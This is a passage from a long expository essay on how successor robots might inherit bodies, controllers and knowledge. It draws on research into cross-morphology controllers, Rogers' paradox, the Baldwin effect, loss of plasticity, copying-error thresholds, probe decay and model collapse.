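On an unusual body, the description seems to matter much more. The team tried the controllers on a real arm called OpenYAM, which is shorter and lighter than nearly all the training designs and has a gripper new to all the controllers. OmniAct completed 13 of 20 pick-and-place trials, while the rival without the description completed none. A controller from another laboratory, which had trained on this kind of arm, completed 7. With 20 trials each, the difference between 13 and 7 could be partly luck, but luck would hardly explain the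 difference between 13 and none.

OmniAct also used different movements for different bodies. A short arm took an object at the limit of its reach from the side, with the gripper nearly flat, while a longer arm picked up an object at the same distance from above. An inherited list of movements could not adapt in this way. Of these experiments, OmniAct comes closest to producing a new robot that understands its own improvements, although the tasks were simple and every robot was a single arm on a fixed base.

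Results for whole-body controllers are more mixed. Spraggett (2025), in *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies*, trained a single controller to get small humanoids back on their feet after a fall. Spraggett simulated seven models, from 48 to 81 cm tall, and tested the controller on each one after training it on the other six. It succeeded 72% of the time on one unseen robot but only 17% to 42% on the other six. The controller received no description of the body, so it had to infer the differences from how the robot moved.

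The choice of training robots made a big difference. Success on the easiest unseen robot rose to 86% with four well-chosen training robots, but was at most 16% with three from the extremes of the range and none in between. This is a reason to keep records of a lineage's intermediate generations, because a controller trained only on the founder and a few radical designs might fail on a design between them.

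Sharing also helped the tallest of the seven robots, which did very badly with a controller trained on it alone. A shared controller raised its success rate by 61 percentage points, to 81%. So experience from older bodies can sometimes give a robot a skill that it would not learn by practicing in its own body.

*RecMorph*, from September 2026, is a controller for walking and similar movement. It passes information between limbs in both directions along the robot's body before computing how to move each joint. Rao and colleagues trained it on 100 simulated bodies and found that it kept working better than rival controllers when they altered the bodies' masses, dimensions or arrangement of limbs. They also ran one version on two real four-legged robots, the Unitree Go1 and Go2, and it completed 40 trials of 15 seconds each without a fall.

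The hardware result is limited because both robots had been in the training set, so neither body was new to the controller. Each robot also kept low-level settings that people had chosen for its model, including its standard pose, its joint limits and how strongly its motors respond. A redesigned successor would need a source for these settings. In simulation on slippery ground, the shared controller fell in 77% of attempts, even though it had trained on those robots, against 28% for controllers trained separately for each robot. On normal ground, it had fallen less often than they did.

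The format of the description can matter as much as its content. RecMorph lists a robot's limbs in order, but several orders are equally correct. For example, the left leg can come before or after the right. When the team changed the order in which the same bodies' limbs were listed, a trained controller's performance fell by more than 60%. Shuffling the order during training reduced the loss to between 4% and 7%. A lineage could have this problem if a later generation reorganized its design files, even without changing its hardware.

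Descriptions do not always help. When Lin and colleagues gave their walking controller a description of the robot's body, unfamiliar robots stayed up for an average of 41% of the test period, compared with 58% without it. Their controller had trained on only three robot models, whereas OmniAct had hundreds of thousands of bodies to compare. The descriptions of the three models had almost nothing in common, so the network could learn to recognize each model without learning how a longer leg or a heavier trunk affects walking.

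*Embedding Morphology into Transformers for Cross-Robot Policy Learning* (Suzuki, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that building a simulated arm's joint structure into the controller raised the arm's success rate from 19.7% to 47.4%. But the team tested the method only on robots in the training data, and results got worse on one of the three tasks.

This is awkward for a small lineage, because ten generations of desert robots would provide at most ten designs to learn from, all closely related. Like Fan and colleagues, the robots would have to invent a huge number of bodies in simulation, most of which nobody would ever build.

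### What a redesigned robot still has to learn

How much a new robot must learn depends on what its inherited knowledge is about. Some of the desert robots' lessons concern the site and still apply when the robot's body changes. Old clamps still crack if a gripper squeezes them too hard, and the steps for replacing a panel stay in the same order. Other lessons concern the robot itself, such as how far to turn the elbow or how quickly to shift its weight.

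Knowledge about the body and knowledge about the world are easy to confuse because a controller stores them together. A safe grip recorded as 25 newtons is still usable by a successor with an accurate force sensor, but the same grip recorded as a motor current is wrong once the motor changes. Many skills also depend on both the body and the world. Going sideways down a loose slope may be safe for a 40 kg robot but not for an 80 kg one. Robots whose successors may be redesigned should therefore record lessons in terms of objects and results where possible, and leave a separate part of the controller to convert them into movements. The experiment with the five-fingered hand worked roughly this way, by transferring where to put two fingertips.

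General knowledge of the world does not replace knowledge of the body. Fan and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, control the unfamiliar arms. On the tasks that both models attempted, Astra succeeded 41.1% of the time and OmniAct 64.7% with the same number of steps. With twice as many steps, Astra reached 54.8%, because it kept trying different approaches. OmniAct has 400 million weights, which is small for a modern network, but it had been trained to move arms.

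A newborn robot has an advantage over a newborn animal because its parent can read every length, weight and joint of the new body from the description before that body exists. As with distillation, the parent could do the training during construction, using a simulated copy of the body. There should be time for this, since Lin and colleagues adapted their walking controller to new robots in under 30 minutes. Some learning would still be needed for the new design, even if the newborn did none of it.

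The plans do not cover everything. *From real-time adaptation to social learning in robot ecosystems* points out that manufacturing is imperfect and simulations differ from reality, so even a robot built to a proven design may need to adjust. Before Lin and colleagues adapted their walking controller, it was jerky on real hardware and drifted off its commanded speed. Some practice in the real body, possibly brief, would fix much of this. The newborn therefore needs some ability to learn, though its designers can decide how much to leave it.

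"No learning needed" is therefore nearly true for a successor with the same body, at least for skills the fleet has already practiced. If the new body has the same joints but different weights or proportions, the successor can probably stand and move about, but inaccurately until it or its parent makes corrections. If the joints are arranged differently, the best controllers of 2026 fail at about a third of simple jobs on the first attempt. That rate could be acceptable when the desert robots pick up loose tools, but probably not when they handle glass panels.

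## What a robot gains and loses by being built already knowing

A successor with the same kind of body as its parent can often load everything its work requires and start without any training of its own. The population as a whole still has to keep learning, because the work will eventually require something that none of its robots know. Sooner or later the desert site will get a new kind of clamp, or a flood will change the shape of the slopes, and some robot, person or simulation will have to find out what to do.

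When a robot is built already knowing a skill, the learning has often happened elsewhere, for example in simulation. In *Learning Locomotion Skills in Evolvable Robots*, Lan, van Hooft and colleagues (2020) worked with three real robots: a "spider", a "gecko" and an offspring whose body combined theirs. For each robot, a program tried 1,500 controllers in simulation, for one minute each, and finished in about an hour. On a real robot, the trials alone would have taken 25 hours, and charging, repositioning and breakdowns would have extended that to several days. The real offspring did no learning in its own body, but with the controller from its simulated trials, it walked to a target. It also followed a moving target, although the program had trained it only to walk straight ahead.

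### Born competent or born helpless

Animal species differ greatly in how much they inherit and how much they learn. Biologists call a species precocial if its young can do a lot at birth, like chicks that peck for food soon after they hatch, and altricial if its young are helpless, like human babies. Sloman and Chappell (2005), in *The Altricial-Precocial Spectrum for Robots*, applied the distinction to machines. They argued that it describes skills better than species, since most animals have some skills of each kind, and that robots should have a similar mixture.

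They gave three conditions that favor being born with a skill:

- **No opportunity to learn it:** young blackcaps, a kind of warbler, make their first migration alone.
- **Mistakes are too dangerous:** a salmon that has to learn which fish are predators may not survive the lesson.
- **No time:** a wildebeest calf has to run with the herd soon after birth.

Learning works better than inborn knowledge when the environment is unpredictable, or when an animal faces conditions its ancestors never met. Grass stays much the same from one generation to the next, but the behavior of fleeing prey varies, which may be why grazing animals tend to be born more capable than hunters.

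Sloman and Chappell suggested inborn skills for robots that do jobs like flight control, where the task is fairly constant and a beginner's mistake could be disastrous. A robot that looks after elderly people would need to learn, because the work varies so much from home to home. The desert robots do both kinds of work. They should be built knowing that a live cable is dangerous, but they can't inherit knowledge of what next year's clamps will be like.

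Inheritance can also improve learning. Rats readily learn to connect a taste with sickness, or a noise with an electric shock, but in one experiment they couldn't learn to connect a noise with sickness. They inherit a bias about which causes to consider. Sloman and Chappell thought the most powerful learners, including humans, inherit a lot of abstract knowledge about how environments can differ. A desert robot could inherit the knowledge that clamps vary in brittleness and grip, along with a safe way to test a new one. That would be more useful at a new site than the number 25.

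One reason for combining inherited knowledge with learning doesn't carry over well to robots. An animal's genome may be too small to hold everything the adult needs to know, so the animal has to learn the rest. A robot's memory is cheap and can hold far more than the robot will ever use, but it can't hold knowledge that nobody has yet.

### What childhood is for

Human childhood is long and uses a lot of energy. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (Gopnik, 2020) reports that chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about the age of seven, but human children can't support themselves until at least 15, even in foraging societies. The brain of a resting four-year-old uses more than 60% of the child's energy. A robot that works on its first day avoids the equivalent of this childhood, and its parent can go straight back to work.

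Gopnik argues that humans benefit from depending on adults as children because it lets them explore. Anyone who acts in an uncertain world has to choose between exploiting what they know and exploring alternatives that may be worse. For example, a new restaurant might be terrible or might become your favorite, but you learn nothing by going back to one you already know is good. Children can explore widely because adults feed and protect them. They are bad at planning and concentrating, which makes them poor workers, but those weaknesses may come with a willingness to consider possibilities that adults dismiss.

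In one experiment Gopnik describes, participants placed blocks on a machine, and each block brought either a reward or a penalty. The rule combined two features, so that black striped blocks brought a penalty, while black spotted and white striped ones brought a reward. After a single penalty, adults tended to assume that one feature explained it, for example that all black blocks were bad. They then avoided every black block, so they never saw the evidence that would have corrected them. Preschool children kept trying all the blocks and learned the real rule.

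A robot could inherit its parent's mistake. Suppose a parent breaks one black clamp and stops touching black clamps. Its successors load the same habit, so they never find out that only the older black clamps are brittle. Their records contain no failures with black clamps because the successors never tried to use one.

There is fairly good evidence that children explore more than adults, but *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development* notes that the cause of the change with age is still unclear. Robots also don't have to copy the human timetable, because designers can set how readily a controller tries something new and change that setting at any age. So the argument supports giving some robots time and protection to explore, but doesn't show that they have to explore at the start of life.

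Some of the robots could explore for the rest. Gopnik mentions honeybees, whose scouts look for food while other workers collect it. Childhood has one advantage over this arrangement, because the child who explores grows up to be the adult who benefits. A scout's discoveries mostly benefit others, so it is unclear why any individual would be a scout.

### How long copied knowledge stays useful

A simple model shows when copying knowledge is better than learning it. Suppose up-to-date knowledge is worth 100 units to a robot over its working life, and learning it from scratch uses up 20 units of that value in time, energy and broken clamps, leaving a net gain of 80. Copying uses up none, but in each generation there is a 5% chance that the world changes permanently and makes all older knowledge worthless.

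A robot that copies knowledge from one generation ago gets 95 on average, which is clearly better than 80. If nobody updates the record after that, a copier n generations later can expect

100 × 0.95^n

| Generations since anyone learned | Copier's expected value | Learner's value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0 | 80 |
| 2 | 90.3 | 80 |
| 3 | 85.7 | 80 |
| 4 | 81.5 | 80 |
| 5 | 77.4 | 80 |

Copying falls behind in the fifth generation. In a more stable world, with a 1% chance of change per generation, it would stay ahead until the 23rd.

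These averages make the decline look more gradual than it would be. In this model, every robot that loaded the same record performs at 100 until the world changes, then drops to zero. An inspector couldn't tell from good results in the first four generations whether the population could cope with a change.

### Why copying may not make a population better off

In reality, some robots would probably learn while others copied. The anthropologist Alan Rogers modeled this kind of mixture in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), using an imaginary animal he called the snerdwump. Some snerdwumps learn from the environment, though the process of learning itself reduces their fitness. The rest copy a random member of the previous generation, who may also have been a copier.

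Let p be the share of copiers. A copied behavior comes from someone who learned it one generation ago with probability 1 − p, two generations ago with probability p(1 − p), and so on. The older it is, the more likely the world has changed since. With the numbers above, adding up all the possibilities gives a copier an expected value of

100 × 0.95(1 − p) / (1 − 0.95p)

| Share of copiers | Copier's value | Learner's value | Population average |
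|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 95 | 80 | 80 |
| 50% | 90.5 | 80 | 85.2 |
| 79% | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 90% | 65.5 | 80 | 67 |

While copiers are rare, they do better than learners, so they leave more offspring and their share grows. It stops growing at about 79%, where both groups get 80, the same as everyone would get if copying were impossible. The population does best when about half of it copies, but natural selection raises the share of copiers past that point. This result is known as Rogers' paradox.

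The same thing could happen to the desert robots if the ones that did the most work built the most successors and passed on their habit of learning or copying. Robots that stopped to experiment would do less work and build fewer successors, until the population was no better off than one that had never shared anything.

A shared store doesn't solve this by itself. Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, added an AI system to a simulated population of 1,000. The system learned from everyone at once, and anyone could copy it with no effort. The share of agents whose behavior suited the current environment settled at about 58%, the same as with individual learning alone. Making the AI system relatively easier or more reliable to learn from made no difference. The system only averaged what the population already knew, and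 its convenience drew agents away from learning anything new.

What helps is controlling who copies whom. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) reports a similar simulation in which the paradox disappeared when a coordinating program directed each learner to a particular agent. In the desert model, suppose the designers make 10 robots out of 1,000 learn afresh in every generation and write their results back to a shared store. The other 990 load what those robots found in the previous generation, and get 95 each. The average is

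(10 × 80 + 990 × 95) / 1,000 = 94.9

If the 10 learners finish before the others load, the figure rises to 99.8. So a very small number of learners can keep a large population up to date, provided the others copy them and not a random neighbor.

This is harder than it looks in the model, which assumes that learners always succeed. In the simulation by Collins and colleagues, an attempt at individual learning worked only 66% of the time. At that rate, a store with one learner would miss a change about a third of the time, while ten learners working independently would all fail only about twice in 100,000 generations. But the store would still need a way to identify the successful learners, and robots at different sites might need different lessons.

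Learners get 80 while the other robots get 95 or more, so they would gradually disappear if the most productive robots built the most successors. To keep them, the designers would have to assign some robots to learn regardless of output, or count useful discoveries as output.

### Learning only when copying fails

Alternatively, every robot could keep the ability to learn and use it only when necessary. *Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) analyzes a strategy of copying first and learning individually only if the copied behavior proves unsatisfactory. Enquist and colleagues found that this strategy always beats pure copying and usually beats pure individual learning. It should also resist takeover by other strategies unless copying is very inaccurate or takes a lot of resources, or the environment changes very quickly.

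In the desert model, a robot that does this has a 95% chance of inheriting knowledge that still works, worth 100, and a 5% chance of having to learn, which leaves it with 80:

0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 80 = 99

This is almost as good as never having to learn, and 19 out of 20 robots never have to. Learning would look unnecessary in this population, but if the designers removed it to save money, the average would fall to 95 in the next generation and keep falling.

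The calculation assumes that a robot notices right away, without spending resources on checking, when its inherited knowledge has stopped working. That's reasonable for a clamp that cracks in its gripper, but not for a cleaning method that slowly scratches the glass and reduces the panels' output ten years later. The strategy also reacts only to failure, so if someone invents a better tool while the old one still works, nothing prompts the robots to try it.

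Where knowledge can improve without limit, individual robots may have even less reason to improve it. In *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, Miu, Rendell and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament of 51 computer strategies. In each round, an agent could use a behavior it knew, discover a new one, copy one from another agent or improve one it already had. Agents earned payoffs only by using a behavior. Every agent was better off in a population with highly improved behaviors, but agents generally did not benefit from making the improvements themselves, because they earned nothing that round and others could then copy the result.

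The best strategies made improvements only under restricted conditions. Once behaviors were highly refined, a strategy of copying once and never learning again could invade and do better. The populations then used only a few behaviors and lost their knowledge of most others, much as Lamarckian inheritance made simulated robot bodies more alike. Miu and colleagues note that agents in their simulation could not combine behaviors or cooperate on inventions, both of which add variety in human societies.

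In one successful strategy, agents made improvements only when they were old, which limited the earnings they gave up. Humans need to explore in childhood because they have to live off what they find. Exploring late might suit robots better, because a robot with write-back can leave its discoveries to its successors. A desert robot with worn joints could spend its last months trying risky methods on damaged panels, as long as it recorded the results before it broke down.

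The value of copying also depends on location. *Rogers' paradox recast and resolved* found that pure copying sometimes raises average fitness when the simulated population is spread out in space. In the tournament, agents that moved to a new area benefited from copying the residents, and differences between areas helped preserve variety. A desert robot sent to a new site should perhaps load its skills from the robots already there, even if its own parent had a better record.

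### How learning can guide evolution

Learning can also help a lineage even when its members don't inherit what their ancestors learned. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed this in 1896, and it is now called the Baldwin effect. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) demonstrated it with a very simple simulation.

Each simulated organism has a network of 20 possible connections, each either present or absent. Only one of the 2^20 (about a million) combinations is any use. Each connection has a gene that fixes it as present, fixes it as absent or leaves it open. During its life, the organism tries random settings for its open connections and keeps the right combination if it finds it. Its offspring inherit the original genes, with the same connections left open, so the inheritance is Darwinian.

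Without learning, an organism with 19 correct connections scores no better than one with none, so evolution has nothing to select until an organism gets all 20 right by chance. If organisms can learn, one with ten correct genes and ten open ones has to search only 1,024 combinations, and 1,000 random tries give it about a 62% chance of success. With 15 correct genes and five open, there are only 32 combinations. Houghton later commented that learning gives value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless. Hinton and Nowlan found that evolution with learning solved the problem after producing far fewer than a million organisms, while evolution without learning never solved it.

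They also noticed very little evolutionary pressure to set the last few connections genetically. An organism with two open connections has only four combinations to try, so it learns the right one almost immediately and gains little from being born with it. Darwinian evolution may therefore produce robots that are nearly competent at birth and need a few minutes of practice. If a designer removed this short infancy as pointless, a robot that started with random settings for its two open connections would have a one in four chance of working.

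Write-back does the same job much faster, when it is possible. Hinton and Nowlan warned that it might not be, because a description can shape a brain through a long process of growth and learning. To write a lesson back, a program would have to work backwards through that process to find which change in the description would have produced the learned result. The simulated robots that used write-back successfully had descriptions designed to make this easy.

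Practice cannot change the description a robot is built from to give it a better forearm, but learning can reveal which bodies have the most potential. *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* (Luo, Stuurman and colleagues, 2021) compared simulated robots scored at birth with robots scored after a period of learning. With learning, the population reached a given level of performance in fewer generations and evolved different bodies. The improvement from learning also grew over the generations, so evolution was producing bodies better suited to learning.

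This matters more for real robots, because their bodies take so long to build. Luo and colleagues give an example where building a robot takes 12 hours, preparing and installing a new controller takes ten seconds, and a test takes a minute. Trying 1,000 new robots would then take about 501 days, while trying 1,000 controllers in an existing robot would take less than a day.

### Inherited behavior without any learning

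Many systems for evolving robots let newborns learn right after birth, which makes it hard to tell how much of their behavior they inherited. In *Machine Zygote* (September 2026), Saad Saoud removed learning altogether, using a simulation in which the newborns are simple two-wheeled robots.

Each parent has a list of 102 numbers. The program makes small random changes to both lists and combines them, taking most of the numbers at random from one parent or the other. The combined list controls a simulated growth process in which eight identical modules develop different roles and connections. The program then keeps the resulting controller fixed while it records how the newborn moves.

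Saad Saoud crossed four founders in all 16 combinations and produced 40 offspring from each combination, 640 in total. Both parents had a significant effect on five of the six traits: speed, rhythm of movement, tendency to turn, coordination between modules and distance explored. The exception was the time a newborn took to recover from a disturbance. More than a quarter of the newborns had not recovered when the test ended, so this measurement was weak.

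To check that the parents were the cause, the program replaced one parent of each of 60 newborns and kept everything else the same, including the random mutations. On the same five traits, replacing either parent changed the behavior more than using new random mutations did.

One of the preregistered hypotheses failed. Saad Saoud had expected that newborns would need the growth process, which unfolds over time, to organize their behavior. When the program skipped it and calculated the modules' states directly from the inherited numbers, the average behavior did not change significantly. The growth process affected how much of the variation came from the parents, but inheritance was possible without it.

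The experiment shows that a newborn's behavior can depend on two parents before it learns anything, but not that newborns can inherit a useful skill. The founders' numbers came from a mathematical construction rather than experience, and the newborns had no task to perform. An inherited tendency to turn left, for example, may not help a robot. The two robots that loaded a fleet's skills and packed phones without practice are much better evidence of inherited competence.

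### When inherited knowledge gets in the way of learning

An animal's offspring inherits genes and grows a new brain, but a robot can copy its trained network into its successor's new body. If each robot works for five years, the tenth generation starts with a network that has had 45 years of training. That network may do its job very well but have trouble learning a different one.

Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams demonstrated a version of this problem in 2020. They trained image-recognition networks on part of a data set and then continued training them on all of it. These networks were less accurate on new images than networks trained from random weights on the full data set. Shrinking the old weights and adding a little random noise before the second round of training largely fixed the problem.

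In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed that over a much longer series of tasks, standard networks gradually got worse at learning each new one, until they did little better than a far simpler kind of model. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, in which new training overwrites old skills. A robot that forgets how to walk down a slope can reload an earlier copy of its weights, but reloading won't restore its ability to learn if every recent copy has lost plasticity.

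One reason is that units in a network can stop responding. A common type of unit adds up its inputs and outputs zero if the total is negative. Training adjusts a unit's weights according to how they affect the network's output, so a unit that outputs zero in every situation gets no adjustments and keeps outputting zero. Weights also tend to grow during long training, so an adjustment of the same size has less effect. A robot that receives an exact copy of the network inherits both problems.

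Dohare and colleagues kept their networks able to learn by resetting a few of the least useful units from time to time. Distillation might also help a robot lineage, since the successor would learn the parent's skill starting from fresh weights.

Robots can improve a shared controller within a few hours, as the 16 tea-making robots did. This suggests that a newly built robot could quickly learn a small correction, but it is little evidence about a network that has been learning for ten generations.

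Sloman and Chappell anticipated a more general form of this problem in 2005. An inborn skill can commit an animal to the wrong building blocks for a skill it needs later, and rebuilding them may be harder than starting with nothing. For example, a controller that learned every task with a two-fingered gripper might represent each object by the two best places to pinch it. A five-fingered successor that inherited this controller could pick things up on its first day, but might take longer to learn to turn a screw than a robot that had never learned to pinch.

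### Skills without reasons

Robots and people can both use a skill without knowing why it works. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of experiments on cultural evolution, describes chains of participants who modify an object or a solution and pass it on. The results can improve from one participant to the next even though nobody understands why the changes help, as long as people copy the solutions that work best.

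*Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* notes that copying whatever works best filters out poor solutions when feedback is immediate and accurate, but that improvement is slower when feedback is noisy or delayed. Robots could therefore refine their grip on a clamp without understanding how clamps work. They would have more trouble improving a maintenance schedule whose effects take eight years to appear, because several generations might have copied it by then.

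Skills copied without the reasons behind them also accumulate unnecessary steps. Suppose a desert robot had a slow camera and learned to wait two seconds before closing its gripper. Its successors have faster cameras but inherit the pause. Human children also copy an adult's pointless actions along with the useful ones, which psychologists call over-imitation. Gopnik points out that whether they do this depends on how much they understand about the task and whether the adult seems to be acting deliberately or by accident. A robot that loads weights has no demonstrator to watch, and nothing in the weights marks the pause as unnecessary.

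Inherited reasons matter most when conditions change. A robot that inherits only the instruction to use 25 newtons has no basis for choosing a different force when a clamp slips. If it also inherits the record that 40 newtons cracked the old clamps because their plastic had become brittle, it can infer that new plastic might take more force. Records of failed attempts are useful for the same reason. If a parent tried 11 ways of freeing a jammed clamp before the twelfth worked, a successor that inherits only the twelfth may repeat all 11 failures when that method stops working. With the full record, it could start with the methods that failed for reasons that no longer apply.

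Handing over such a record along with the weights would take almost no resources compared with building a robot. But some robot still has to work out from a log of cracked clamps that the plastic is brittle, and that takes more ability to learn than the robot's daily work requires.

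## Errors that build up over generations

A log of cracked clamps helps later robots only if it was accurate when written and reaches them intact. Errors can enter a lineage in three ways. A computer can miscopy the description or the weights. Tools can make a part badly from a correct plan. A robot can also learn something false or harmful and record it, and accurate copying then passes it on to every later copy.

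These errors need different remedies. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, notes that coding and redundancy deal with errors in information, while errors in physical parts require measurement, feedback and testing. Neither kind of remedy detects a false lesson, because an error-correcting code protects whatever the robot stored, and a well-made robot can carry out a bad instruction accurately.

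### Faults in copying

Suppose the desert robots' description is 10¹² bits long. That is 125 gigabytes, nearly four times the estimate for NASA's whole lunar factory. If the copier gets one bit in 10¹² wrong, each copy contains one fault on average, and the chance of a perfect copy is

(1 − 10⁻¹²)^(10¹²) ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37

or about 37%. The chance that ten generations pass without a fault is e⁻¹⁰, about 1 in 22,000. Many faults would do nothing, because they would fall in numbers that the robot never uses. But flipping a single bit can also turn a grip of 25 newtons into one of 153.

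Suppose the parent makes three independent copies, and the successor gives each bit the value that at least two of them share. A bit is then wrong only if at least two copies have it wrong, which has a probability of about 3 × (10⁻¹²)², or 3 × 10⁻²⁴. Over the whole description, the expected number of faults falls from 1 to about 3 × 10⁻¹². If every generation used this method, the first fault would appear after about 330 billion generations on average.

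Other methods use fewer resources. A checksum is a short number calculated from the whole description, and it almost certainly changes if any bit does. A parent could throw away each bad copy and try again until the checksums matched, which would take 2.7 attempts on average.

This depends on the copies failing independently. A bug in the copying program could corrupt all three in the same place, and voting can't correct damage that was already in the master when the parent copied it.

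The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out in 1971 what happens to copying molecules that have no such protection. Suppose the best version has L units, each copied with error rate u, and leaves σ times as many copies as its rivals. A fraction e^(−uL) of its copies are perfect, so it can hold its place only if

σ × e^(−uL) > 1, which means uL < ln σ

Past Eigen's threshold, errors destroy copies of the best version faster than its advantage can replace them. The unprotected desert robots have uL = 1, so only about 37% of successors are built without errors. A design that built twice as many successors as its rivals would still lose share of the population every generation, because 2 × 0.37 = 0.74, which is less than 1. It would need to build more than 2.7 times as many to survive. Voting requires some extra memory, but it reduces uL to about 3 × 10⁻¹², so almost any advantage is enough. The formula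 counts every fault as harmful, so it overstates the danger for a description with many unused bits.

### Would self-replicating probes decay?

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, suggested that self-replicating space probes decay through an "error catastrophe". This could explain why nobody has found one in our solar system, even though slow probes could cross the galaxy in a few million years. The phrase also refers to Eigen's threshold, but Kowald drew on Leslie Orgel's 1963 work on ribosomes, the structures in cells that make proteins. Ribosomes contain proteins made by earlier ribosomes, so bad ribosomes could make worse ones even from good genes. Kowald wrote that probes could similarly decay "without a single bit being changed" in their computers. Copying a probe's description more carefully would therefore not prevent this kind of decay.

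He illustrated the idea with a toy model in which each generation works 5% less well than the last. After n generations, a probe's condition is S = 0.95^n, and the time it needs to build a copy is 425 / (S − 0.1) years:

| Generation | Condition | Years to build a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 500 |
| 10 | 60% | 850 |
| 20 | 36% | 1,640 |
| 30 | 21% | 3,700 |
| 40 | 13% | 14,900 |

In generation 45, the probe's condition drops below 10% and replication stops. If the stars are 5 light years apart, the probes never travel more than 225 light years from home.

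The model assumes the decline it illustrates, because any fixed loss per generation eventually reaches the limit. Kowald himself reports that mathematical models of ribosomes allow two outcomes. Below a critical accuracy, errors grow until the system collapses. Above it, they settle at a steady level, and living cells normally stay above it. A simple equation shows how both can happen. If e_n is the error in generation n, a is the fraction of it that the next generation inherits, and b is the new error that each build adds, then

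e_(n+1) = a × e_n + b

With a = 0.5 and b = 5 micrometres, the error rises and levels off near 10 micrometres. With a = 1, it grows by 5 micrometres every generation without limit, which is roughly the assumption in the toy model.

An intact description helps keep *a* below 1. It records how long a forearm should be, so the parent can measure each new forearm and rework or reject a bad one. Error-correcting codes preserve the standard the parts have to meet, though they don't fix the parts themselves. A machine that copied itself by inspecting its own body would lose this protection, since its worn parts would become the plan for the next generation.

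Kowald accepts that a probe could avoid decay, but mainly argues that nobody would build one. Quality checks take time and extra machinery, and builders who live a few thousand years at most would rather have fast results nearby than reliable probes in the distant future. This might be true of most civilizations, but it explains why no probe has arrived only if it is true of every civilization that could have reached us. A single civilization that cared more about durability would be enough to fill the galaxy with probes. Kowald also doesn't estimate how much more time and machinery the extra accuracy would require.

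His argument may apply better to companies. An owner who wants a lot of robots quickly, and expects to replace the design within a few years, has little reason to pay for a reliable hundredth generation. The owner might not need many generations anyway. If every machine makes seven copies, as Feynman hoped each Autofac would, the first machine and seven generations of descendants total 960,800 machines.

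### Worn tools and better tools

A cutter gets blunter as it works, so later parts may come out slightly too large. A machine with a worn slide cuts a slightly curved slide for its successor, and that slide then wears too. Small errors also add up within one robot. If ten parts fitted end to end are each off by 0.1 mm, and the errors are random, the assembly is typically off by about 0.3 mm. If the same worn machine made all ten parts 0.1 mm too long, the assembly is off by 1 mm.

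A robot with such faults might still work well for years but be unable to build a successor, because carrying a panel takes much less precision than making a bearing. A day of ordinary work would not reveal this problem, but NASA's proposed fertility test would, because the second robot has to build a third.

Machine tools don't have to lose precision with each generation. Modern ones descend from hand tools, so some generations must have been more precise than the tools that made them. When a critic asked Feynman how much precision an Autofac would lose with each copy, he replied that machinists had worked out between 1750 and 1840 how to make more precise tools from less precise ones, and that Autofacs would only need to apply a little of this knowledge in each generation to maintain their precision.

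One example is the three-plate method, which the English engineer Joseph Whitworth publicized in 1840. A machinist puts dye on one metal plate, presses it against another and scrapes away the high spots until the two match. They may still not be flat, because a bulging plate fits a hollow one. So the machinist adds a third plate and works until every pair matches. If the plates' curvatures are a, b and c, then a = −b, a = −c and b = −c. These equations hold only if all three curvatures are zero, so the plates must be flat, even though the machinist had no flat surface to start from.

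Averaging also reduces errors. A long nut that grips 50 threads of a screw follows their average position. If the threads have random errors of 20 micrometres, the nut's error is about 20 / √50, or 3 micrometres. The nut can then guide the cutting of a more accurate screw.

Neither method can recover a lost unit of length. If every thread is 1% too long, the average will also be 1% too long. A lineage in which each robot copied its parent's ruler could slowly change size. Its parts would still fit one another, but not the bought motors or the panel clamps. With a random error of 0.1% per copy, the typical error after 100 generations would be 1%. If each robot instead checked its ruler against the founder's gauge, or against the known wavelength of a laser, the error would stay at about 0.1%.

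Vitamins, such as bearings and cutting tools from an ordinary factory, protect a lineage in a similar way because they are as accurate for the hundredth generation as for the first. Machines with nearly full closure would have to maintain that precision themselves. Nobody has run a lineage of such machines, so how fast they would decay is unknown.

### Lessons that wear thin

An exact copy of a robot's weights preserves what the robot has learned. But a successor with a new kind of network may have to learn from its parent's outputs, a process called distillation, and repeating this over many generations can lose knowledge even if no robot teaches anything false.

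Suppose sand jams one clamp in 1,000, and each parent passes on 1,000 examples chosen at random. There is a 37% chance that none of them shows a jam, in which case the successor has nothing about jams to teach. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes this process, which it calls model collapse, in AI models that generate text or images. Rare cases disappear first, and later models may bear little resemblance to the original data. The paper attributes the collapse to the limited number of examples, networks that can't represent the data fully, and imperfect training methods.

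Researchers tested a small language model with 125 million weights, training each generation on text generated by the previous one. Later generations were worse at predicting the original text and produced some text that the first model would never have produced. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the damage was minor.

Later research suggested that the problem was much easier to avoid. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that most earlier studies had replaced the old data in every generation. The team trained series of language models on short stories and found that the models got steadily worse when the data was replaced, but not when they kept the original stories and added each generation's output to them.

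They also proved this for a simple linear model. If the first generation has one unit of error and each generation replaces the data, the error after n generations is n units. If the data accumulate, new errors make up a smaller and smaller share of the total, and the error stays below

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

After ten generations, the error is 10 units in the first case and about 1.5 in the second. Using more purely machine-made data is not enough, because the error still grows without limit, though slowly. Accumulation also worked less well for one kind of image model, which gradually lost details such as glasses from the faces it produced.

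In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight different definitions of model collapse in the research. They interpret the 2024 language-model experiment as showing that error rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They consider the catastrophic forecasts unrealistic but take the loss of rare cases seriously. Rare cases matter a great deal to robots because an unusual clamp or slope is often what causes damage. A lineage should therefore keep its founder's original records and add to them. The 96-robot fleet system instead stores only recent successes.

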